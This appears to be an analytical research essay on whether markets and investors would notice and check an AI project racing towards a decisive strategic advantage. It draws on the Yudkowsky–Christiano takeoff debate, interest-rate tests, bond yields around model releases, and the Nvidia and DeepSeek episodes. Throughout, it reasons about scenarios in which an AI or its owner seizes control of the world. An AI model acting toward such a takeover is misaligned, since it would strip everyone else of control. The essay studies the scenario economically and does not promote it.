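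A better example comes from the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, where a reader called Vaniver pointed out that OpenAI could sell GPT-3 as a commercial product but not GPT-2, and that nobody could have worked out from the smooth improvement in text prediction when the models would become good enough to sell. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue at some point. Edouard Harris added that developers increase the size of their models in large steps, so one model may be unable to do arithmetic while its successor is already halfway to mastering it, even if a model of intermediate size would have been a little better than the first.

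Barnett's reply is enough for ordinary products, which start small and take years to grow, but not for the case that worried Vaniver and Harris, in which a new model is able to escape human control and the previous one was not. A company could have sold the earlier model at a large profit and still have no experience of the new ability.

One reader suggested that evolution had done a kind of research and development before it suddenly produced humans. Christiano answered that evolution has no foresight. His argument depends on foresight, since someone has to foresee the profits and invest. If people cannot predict what the next model will do, their position is a little more like evolution's.

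#### Whether the owner can sell it

Yudkowsky argued that regulation could keep early AI from earning much. He observed that researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. In another of his examples, a company could build a true self-driving car using the same technology with which it is about to end the world. Regulators would take a few years to approve the car, and the world would end before then.

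An almost complete technology may also be nearly worthless under existing rules. A car that can drive itself in 99 per cent of situations is not much use on ordinary roads. It would work well in a new city where every car drove itself, but it is hard to get permission to build such a city.

Christiano accepted that some places would refuse to let AI build things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He said AI could help make factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year by taking over existing research and development, without persuading any regulator to approve a new kind of product.

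Software has turned out to be the easiest route to profit, because a company can sell coding help to businesses without waiting for permits. Legal barriers therefore seem too weak to remove the profits Christiano's argument relies on, at least until governments restrict AI itself. Where the law does block a product, investors are right to value that product at very little.

Christiano himself said he found a fast takeoff more plausible if it came from such frictions than from the nature of intelligence. The disagreement would then mostly be about how well civilisation uses what it already has.

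#### Secrets and misjudgements

A secret discovery can keep rivals from following even if market prices are efficient. Only the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis requires the discoverer's share price to reflect the secret, and few economists believe that form, since people make money from inside information.

The case is different if the evidence is public and investors misread it. Yudkowsky argued that this happens even in the markets where it should be least likely. In September 2021, share prices fell because of fears about Evergrande, a Chinese property developer with enormous debts. He had already been reading about its troubles for several weeks. He asked why anybody should expect investment in AI to come early and rise smoothly if stock markets could react that late.

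Christiano replied that the market had fallen by 1.5 per cent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2 per cent fall was close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings in the shares most exposed to Evergrande.

A late fall in a share price does not prove that investors ignored public information. Suppose a collapse would take 10 per cent off a share's value and investors give it a 20 per cent chance. They should mark the share down by 2 per cent in advance. If the collapse then happens, the price falls by about another 8 per cent, even though both prices were right when investors set them.

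Yudkowsky's broader point does not depend on Evergrande. Anybody with a brokerage account can correct a mispriced share within seconds, but pursuing a neglected line of AI research requires assembling a team and buying many chips. Mistakes in investment should therefore last much longer than mistakes in prices.

#### How fast money can close a gap

Suppose investors learn today that one company will build a decisive AI in six months. A newcomer might need a month to convince its backers, two months to raise the money, 18 months to build a data centre and three months to train a model. It would finish 18 months after the leader. An established rival that already has the chips and staff might need only a month to change its plans and three months to train a model, so it would finish two months before the leader.

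Spending money through existing companies is therefore much more effective than spending it through new ones. A reader of Kokotajlo's post drew a similar lesson from battleships. A country with a better design gained little from it, because every other country with suitable shipyards switched to the new design and the race started again. The reader thought a serious gap was more likely to open between those with the infrastructure for a new technology and those without it.

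Construction times matter less if people expect the race. Investors who expected such an AI in 2028 could start building in 2026. They would still need to know roughly what to build, because a data centre is useless to a rival that does not know how to train the model.

#### Who gets the prize

Investors would build the $X/2 system to sell it, and the profits from it do not depend on what happens to shareholders after a takeover. Some investors might also pay for the final step because they hope to own the world afterwards, but only if they expected to receive a share.

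Christiano noted that Yudkowsky's argument seemed to rely on the claim that people would not be working on acquiring a decisive strategic advantage. If this is right, a project might be alone near the end because nobody else wanted to pursue that advantage, even though dozens of companies were selling weaker AI. Those companies would still have much of what they needed to follow it.

### A correct price that hides the danger

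Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion because of the profits investors expect from its ordinary business. It also has a 2 per cent chance of gaining control of the world. If it does, its shareholders will receive nothing extra, because the people or the AI in control will keep the gains, so the correct price of the company is still $1 trillion.

The table compares this with two other possibilities. In each case, the price is the average of what shareholders would receive with and without a takeover, weighted by the chance of each, with no discount for risk.

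| What shareholders would hold after a takeover | Price if the chance is 2 per cent | Price if the chance is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Shares worth $1 trillion, as before | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Nothing | $0.98 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Assets worth $100 trillion | $2.98 trillion | $20.8 trillion |

In the first row, the price is the same whether the danger is small or large. An insider who knew that the chance was 20 per cent could not make money by trading on that knowledge, so the price would satisfy even the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis. Yet nobody could learn anything about the danger from the price.

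If shareholders would lose everything, the price falls as the danger grows, but a 2 per cent drop is no larger than many shares lose on an ordinary bad day. The price rises steeply only in the last row, where shareholders expect to share in the conquest. Even then, an outsider would have trouble telling whether investors were paying for a small chance of conquest or a large chance of high software sales.

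If investors expected the takeover to kill everybody, the share price might not fall at all. An investor who sold the shares and bought a house or a government bond would lose those too, so there is no reason for the shares to become cheaper than other assets. The expectation might affect interest rates instead, since people who expect to die soon have less reason to save.

If a takeover using AI would make no difference to what shareholders receive, investors have no reason to pay more or less for the shares, however carefully they have considered it. In an online discussion of AI and efficient markets, one commenter argued that denying that investors have considered the arrival of AI means rejecting the efficient market hypothesis. This may be true of AI's effect on profits, but efficient prices need not reflect such a takeover.

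Christiano used "market failure" to mean that investors had overlooked an enormous profit. Economists also use the term when a business harms people who have no say, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. In this sense, a company that takes a 2 per cent risk of seizing control of the world is already an example of market failure, even if its share price is accurate, because everybody bears the risk while its customers and shareholders get the benefits.

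### Noticing a leader and stopping it

Investors who notice that AI is valuable fund the leader as well as its rivals.

Suppose the leader is worth $1 trillion and the follower $200 billion. Each sells new shares worth 5 per cent of its value, so the leader raises $50 billion and the follower $10 billion. Then a new result convinces investors that AI will be twice as profitable as they had thought. Both companies double in value, and the next time they sell 5 per cent, the leader raises $100 billion and the follower $20 billion.

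The leader still has five times as much money as the follower. If each tenfold increase in spending brings the same improvement in AI, the gap between them stays the same. If crossing some threshold takes $80 billion, the good news lets the leader cross it and leaves the follower far short. The money could also go to ten newcomers with $10 billion each, but none of them could cross the threshold without combining.

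Investors might prefer the follower if its shares were cheap compared with its prospects. They often back the second and third companies in a promising industry, and Christiano relied on this mechanism. But they care whether the follower will make a profit, which it can do while remaining six months behind. If it catches up in time to prevent a takeover, investors earn nothing extra for having prevented it.

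Nvidia's case shows that a company can keep its lead long after competitors notice it. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how Nvidia could sell its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make, if competition worked as Christiano supposed. Christiano replied that the market had been too small to attract serious rivals, and predicted that Nvidia could not keep its prices so high. The market then became enormous and serious rivals entered it, but Nvidia's lead lasted much longer than he expected.

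Yudkowsky's other example was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It has stayed ahead even though its competitors have known for years what they need to match and have spent billions of dollars trying. Neither company is anywhere near dominating the world, so the examples show only that a visible, profitable lead can last for years in an industry full of well-informed investors.

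Investors who are worried about a company can do little to stop it by selling its shares. If they sold enough to push the price below what expected profits justify, others would buy and the price would recover. The more efficient the market, the sooner this would happen. Worried investors could have more influence by keeping their shares and voting against management, if the company gives shareholders that much power.

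Kokotajlo expected money to be even easier to find as human-level AI got close. He thought a company with astounding technology that seemed only a few years from human-level AI would have no trouble attracting rich backers, even if it stopped selling its products. Some of the people who noticed the danger might decide they wanted to be on the winning side.

A high share price could alert governments, which have the power to stop a company. But governments could not tell from the price alone whether the company was about to become very profitable or very dangerous, and a government that taxes the profits may be reluctant to investigate.

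### Which leaders need a market failure

Christiano's argument works well against a project nobody has heard of but badly against one that everybody is watching. The figures in this comparison are invented but typical of the two cases.

| | Unknown project | Well-funded leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of its strongest AI | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Nearest rival | Nobody on the same path | Spends $40 billion and is six months behind |
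| Earlier, weaker versions | Earned almost nothing | Earned billions |
| Did investors overlook a huge profit? | Yes, unless the path was secret or the weaker versions were useless | No |

The unknown project is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Anyone who expects such a project has to explain why nobody spent $50 million six months earlier. The reason could be a secret, a technological threshold, or misjudgement by investors. Each is possible, but a surprise on this scale would be very rare.

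The case of the well-funded leader is consistent with everything Christiano said. The leader itself spent $X/2 six months earlier, made absurd profits, and used them to pay for the next model. His argument doesn't require the earlier investor to be a rival. Investors also funded the follower generously, so they didn't neglect the opportunity, but the follower is still six months behind.

A lead of this kind can exist even if both prices and investment are efficient, because investors can fund the follower well but cannot make it start as early as the leader did. Whether the lead becomes decisive depends on how much the AI improves in those six months and on what the leader does with it.

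Christiano could still rely on his argument that slightly worse systems come first and can do almost as much. On this view, the follower's AI can do nearly everything the leader's can, so a six-month lead is too short to give a decisive advantage. This is a claim about technology, so Yudkowsky could reject it without disputing anything Christiano believed about investors.

In a comment on the 2021 discussions, Kokotajlo said he thought there was a good chance that AGI would need less than ten million times as much computing power as the largest models of the time, even with no new ideas. If so, he wrote, the AI industry was not an efficient market, because people should already have been spending far more on it. He was referring to investment, not share prices.

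Kokotajlo argued that if AGI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that the world economy would double between 2025 and 2028 and double again during 2029. He saw no sign in 2021 that such growth was about to begin, so either AGI was further away or takeoff would be faster than Christiano expected. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano and the researcher Ajeya Cotra mostly concluded that AGI was further away, while he himself mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast. He also said that Christiano agreed with the reasoning and thought a fast takeoff was likely if AGI came within ten years.

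The world economy has not grown nearly fast enough to double between 2025 and 2028. So if AGI arrives around 2030, it will probably arrive without the slow takeoff that Christiano described. By this standard, investors would have put in too little money in the early 2020s and a great deal more afterwards.

Another commenter described the whole dispute as being about how tight a constraint market efficiency is. Christiano's intuitions seemed to come from financial markets, where a bargain disappears almost at once, and Yudkowsky's from places where everybody can see a mistake but nobody is paid to correct it. AI companies now compete intensely over products that customers will pay for, so Christiano's picture fits that part of their work well. It fits the work of preventing a takeover much less well, because no customer pays the second-best company to keep the best one in check.

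## What investors and prices have registered

Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, but that alone does not show that they expect it to transform the world, because a company may be valuable simply because businesses will pay for its software. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that does not depend on any company's profits. They argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI either to make the economy grow explosively or to kill everybody, and rates at the time were low.

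### The interest-rate test

The real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation, depends partly on how much people want to save. People who expect to be far richer in ten years, or dead by then, have little reason to save now. When people save less, there is less money to lend and the rate rises.

Economists summarise this as *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. If *ρ* is 1 per cent and *σ* is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. An extra 1 per cent annual chance of human extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

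There is some evidence that people behave this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. They also plotted real interest rates in four countries against growth over the following 10 to 20 years and found that the two tended to rise together. The plots cover only a few decades and overlapping periods, so they contain far fewer independent observations than points.

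Share prices would be a poorer test. They could rise if investors expected AI to make companies rich, but not if investors expected it to kill everybody. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that even a boom might lower share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 now at an interest rate of 3 per cent, but only $15 at 10 per cent.

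The American 30-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. To see what rate investors' expectations would imply, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year, with a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction instead. Their model gave these increases in the 30-year rate:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
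| 50 per cent by 2027 | 13 percentage points |
| 50 per cent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 45 per cent by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 20 per cent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 10 per cent by 2043 | 0.5 points |

They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. Whether the AI was safe made little difference to the result. Raising the chance that it would be unaligned from zero to 100 per cent moved the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent.

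### What has happened to rates since

Real interest rates have risen considerably. Yields on the American government's inflation-adjusted bonds measure these rates directly. The government sold a 30-year bond of this kind at a yield of 2.473 per cent in February 2026, according to Tipswatch's *Will this week's stellar 30-year TIPS auction attract investors?* (2026). In August it sold more of the same bond at 2.973 per cent, the highest rate in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

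If AI explained the whole rise since 2022, and nothing else had changed, the model would imply that investors saw about a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by 2043. But there are more ordinary explanations. *Costliest U.S. bond sale since 2001 is investor warning to Bessent* (Ritchie, 2026) attributes the high yield on ordinary 30-year bonds in August to the government's growing deficit. The ten-year real rate reached 2.903 per cent in November, its highest at auction since 2002, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) attributes to high inflation and an expected rate increase by the central bank.

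Halperin did not think the rise changed the conclusion. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, he said that the 30-year real rate, then 2.75 per cent, was still within its historical range. He thought the rate ruled out a confident expectation of 30 per cent growth soon. He said that an increase in growth from 2 or 3 per cent to 5 per cent would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

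He also thought AI was probably already raising rates in another way. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Meta alone had issued a bond of about $27 billion. This borrowing competes for savings, which can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth.

### Why investors might not bet on it

An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back later. If rates rise, bond prices fall and the investor keeps the difference. Chow and colleagues estimated that a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 per cent of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. They thought at least $1 trillion was at stake in American government bonds alone.

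An investor betting on AI needs other investors to change their minds before the world changes. If they do so two years before AI arrives, the investor has two years to spend the profit. If an AI kills everybody overnight, the investor collects nothing. If AI makes everybody rich, the profit comes when money is least useful.

Chow and colleagues replied that this objection requires both a sudden takeoff and investors who fail to see it coming. They added that someone who expects an early death can borrow and spend now, without waiting for anyone else to agree. In their example, a person who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction next year borrows $10 at no interest and expects to repay an average of only $5.

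This is reasonable advice for an individual, but one person's spending hardly affects interest rates. If a billionaire spent a billion dollars in a year, American consumption would rise by about 0.005 per cent. A commenter on their appendix about stock prices added that nobody pays analysts to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 per cent, whereas a fund can quickly profit from finding a mispriced share. The incentive to correct interest rates may therefore be unusually weak, even if financial markets are otherwise efficient.

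Another objection is that few bond traders were thinking about transformative AI. A price can reflect only what traders have considered, and they can be slow to consider something unfamiliar. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, nearly three weeks after the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency. Defenders of efficient markets answer that a few well-informed investors should be enough to correct prices, because their profits would let them make ever larger bets. But investors cannot increase their bets this way if the profits come only at the end.

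This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, thinks AI might lower the neutral rate over the next few years, even if it raises growth in the long run. The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down.

As PIMCO's view suggests, the formula may be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that any test of market efficiency also tests the model used to calculate the correct price. If the real rate is lower than the model predicts, investors may be ignoring AI, may have good reasons to doubt it, or may be responding in a way the model leaves out.

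Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca use different models and reach opposite conclusions about how AI affects interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are rich when AI arrives will control more of its labour, so competition for wealth raises interest rates well before the technology exists. In the model in his 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

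Interest rates can fall because the economy may grow without most people getting richer. Suppose a worker expects AI to take over her job while the profits go to people who own AI companies. She has good reason to save more, and if many savers do the same, rates fall. Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains but thought they would only weaken the upward effect on rates, since the rich own most of the assets and would save less. The low rates of 2022 were therefore weaker evidence against fast AI progress than they first appeared.

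### Bond yields when new models appear

Too many things affect the overall level of interest rates for us to learn much about AI from it, but sudden changes after AI news may be more informative. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to GPT-5.2's in December 2025.

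Long-term bond yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. These results come from adding up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

To check whether this was luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time using 30 random dates with the same number in each year as the real releases. After correcting for the number of bonds they had examined, a result as extreme as theirs would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 13 per cent of the time with a window of 30.

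Another test compared the real results with those obtained by shifting the whole series of yields forwards or backwards in time, which does not assume that companies release models on random dates. The corresponding figures were 8 and 15 per cent, so the evidence that yields react to releases is suggestive but not conclusive.

The pattern is clearer when releases are separated by whether the expected date of general AI moved earlier or later around them. Andrews and Farboodi measured this using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, and with the shorter window a result this strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. They found no significant change in yields around the other 13.

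Leaving out any one, two or three releases gave a similar result, though not always a statistically significant one. This check matters because some releases came close to other important events. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The 61-day windows around the releases also overlap heavily, and together they total more than twice as many trading days as the study period contains.

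In the simple model, these falls imply that an average release led investors either to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points more slowly each year, or to lower their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see why good news about AI progress would do either.

Unequal gains would explain the falls more naturally, because savers who expect to lose from AI would want more safe assets. Another explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, is that successful AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post co-written by the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, supports this explanation. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which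 counts slightly against it. But the insurance they examined covered only five years, and they say their data cannot settle the question.

A later paper, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), bears more directly on who benefits from AI. It found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This would make sense if investors expected closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely. It could also be a coincidence. DeepSeek released R1, its best-known open model, on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, when investors had other reasons to trade bonds.

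Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in Nvidia's share price, or in American share prices generally, around AI releases. If investors learn anything from the releases, it does not show up in the prices most people would check.

### The 2021 forecasts and what followed

In 2021, Christiano expected investment in AI to climb towards trillions of dollars, which would leave little room for a project to win by spending more than anyone else had thought to. Yudkowsky was thinking of much smaller sums. In their discussion, he imagined an exciting result that would persuade a company's board to "go all in" and spend $100 million on a larger AI.

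Christiano was right about the direction and probably about the scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report based on figures the *Financial Times* compiled after the first quarter. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and much of the computing power serves customers instead of training new models.

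A sudden jump in investment to $1 trillion in one year would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view, but none has occurred. Spending by the four companies was set to rise by 77 per cent in 2026, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about four years. Investment has risen quickly, but not so suddenly that one company could have bought a new kind of AI before its rivals had time to respond.

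His prediction that Nvidia could not keep its prices so far above its costs has done worse. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 65 per cent in mid-2021 and 75 per cent in the financial year that ended in January 2025. On average, Nvidia went from charging about three times production cost to charging four times.

Rivals had a strong incentive to enter this market. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2021 and, according to Fortune, $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips, and AMD sells chips that compete directly with Nvidia's. The forecast could still come true, but five years of enormous profits have not made it happen.

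The companies that build the leading models have also grown very quickly, though many of the figures come from anonymous sources. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported that the company's annualised revenue (its current revenue extended over a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it at more than $40 billion in August 2026. At the end of September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. This latest figure calls for caution because it implies a very large rise in under two months.

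Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are roughly right, two companies are earning similar amounts from AI, as Christiano would expect of a valuable technology that many investors have noticed. Similar revenue does not rule out a decisive lead, because companies with the same revenue can have very different unreleased models.

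Valuations have risen with revenue. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, but that figure is probably far out of date after a year of such growth.

OpenAI's valuation limits how much its investors can be counting on the company taking over the world. Suppose they expected to own $100 trillion of assets after a takeover. Even if the rest of the business were worth nothing, a valuation of $1.4 trillion would imply that they put the chance of a takeover at only about 1.4 per cent. They could think a takeover more likely if they expected it to leave shareholders with nothing. Fast growth alone could justify the valuation, which is 20 times annual revenue of $70 billion.

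### DeepSeek and a late reaction

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, which erased almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The apparent cause was DeepSeek. Investors feared that if good AI was much cheaper to build than they had thought, companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But most of the relevant information was not new:

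- On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model that could compete with leading American ones. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.
- On 20 January 2025, it released R1, which added the ability to reason at length, and described how it had trained the model.
- On 26 January, DeepSeek's app apparently became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.
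- On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell.

Investors therefore had a month to consider V3's cost and four full trading days to consider R1. During those four days, Nvidia's shares rose slightly, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The blogger Liu reposted a note attributed to Morgan Stanley, which he could not verify. According to the note, DeepSeek had published many of its methods about six months earlier, and others were already in the research literature.

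One explanation is that investors were slow to react to information that was already public. If the fall was justified and nothing important became known over the weekend, Nvidia was about 20 per cent overpriced on the Friday. This would contradict the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, under which prices already reflect public information.

Another possibility is that investors panicked. Liu, who had bought more Nvidia shares after trying R1, argued that cheaper AI would make people use much more of it and therefore buy more chips. Nvidia's shares recovered almost 9 per cent the next day, and its quarterly data-centre revenue has since grown to about two and a half times its level when the shares fell. Investors could not have known this in January 2025, but the growth does not suggest that they had been ignoring a serious threat.

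The app's success may also have been real news, because it showed that ordinary people liked the model. This would make the timing less puzzling, though it seems a small reason for a $600 billion loss. Whichever explanation is right, either Friday's price or Monday's was probably badly wrong.

If investors take a month to notice a leader, the delay is not serious at the current pace of AI progress, but it could be if research sped up tenfold. The advance they reacted to was also about as easy to notice as an advance in AI can be, because both the model and its method were published.

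In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published a fictional report dated June 2028, in which companies replace their office workers with AI and consumer spending collapses. The essay spread widely and share prices fell, possibly in response, though no new technology was involved. David Beckworth, who hosts a Mercatus Center podcast, said only that the market had "allegedly" responded to it.

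Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But the essay reported no new facts about AI, so if it did cause the fall, investors were reacting to a future they could have imagined a week earlier. They may react less when information becomes available than when something makes many of them think about it at once.

### Whether prices can expose a secret

Prices sometimes reveal what governments or companies want to hide. Chow and colleagues describe how the economist Armen Alchian worked out that the United States had used lithium in its 1954 hydrogen bomb tests. He saw that the share prices of lithium producers had risen by 461 per cent, while those of companies producing radioactive metals had barely moved. His employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper because he had identified the material correctly.

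This worked because the bomb required an unusual material from a few publicly traded suppliers. Orders to chip makers and power companies might similarly reveal an AI project that needed ten times as many chips as its rivals. A better training method that ran on computers the company already owned would not require such orders. Share prices of the laboratories themselves would not have helped in January 2025 either, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded.

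The study of bond yields suggests that some information may get out before a model's release, since most of the fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days earlier. Andrews and Farboodi note that companies often let outsiders test a model in advance, and METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But GPT-4 existed inside OpenAI for about seven months before its release. The study covers only the 30 trading days before a release, so it cannot show whether anyone outside the company acted on knowledge of the model before then.

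Even a strong signal in interest rates would not identify a leader. If the simple formula is right, a boom led by ten equal companies would raise the real rate in the same way as a boom led by one. If a group seized power without changing growth or anybody's chance of survival, the formula would predict no change in rates.

An employee of the leading project who knew what was coming could still bet against government bonds. But a $10 million bet would be less than a millionth of the about $17 trillion in those bonds that private investors held when Chow and colleagues made their estimate.
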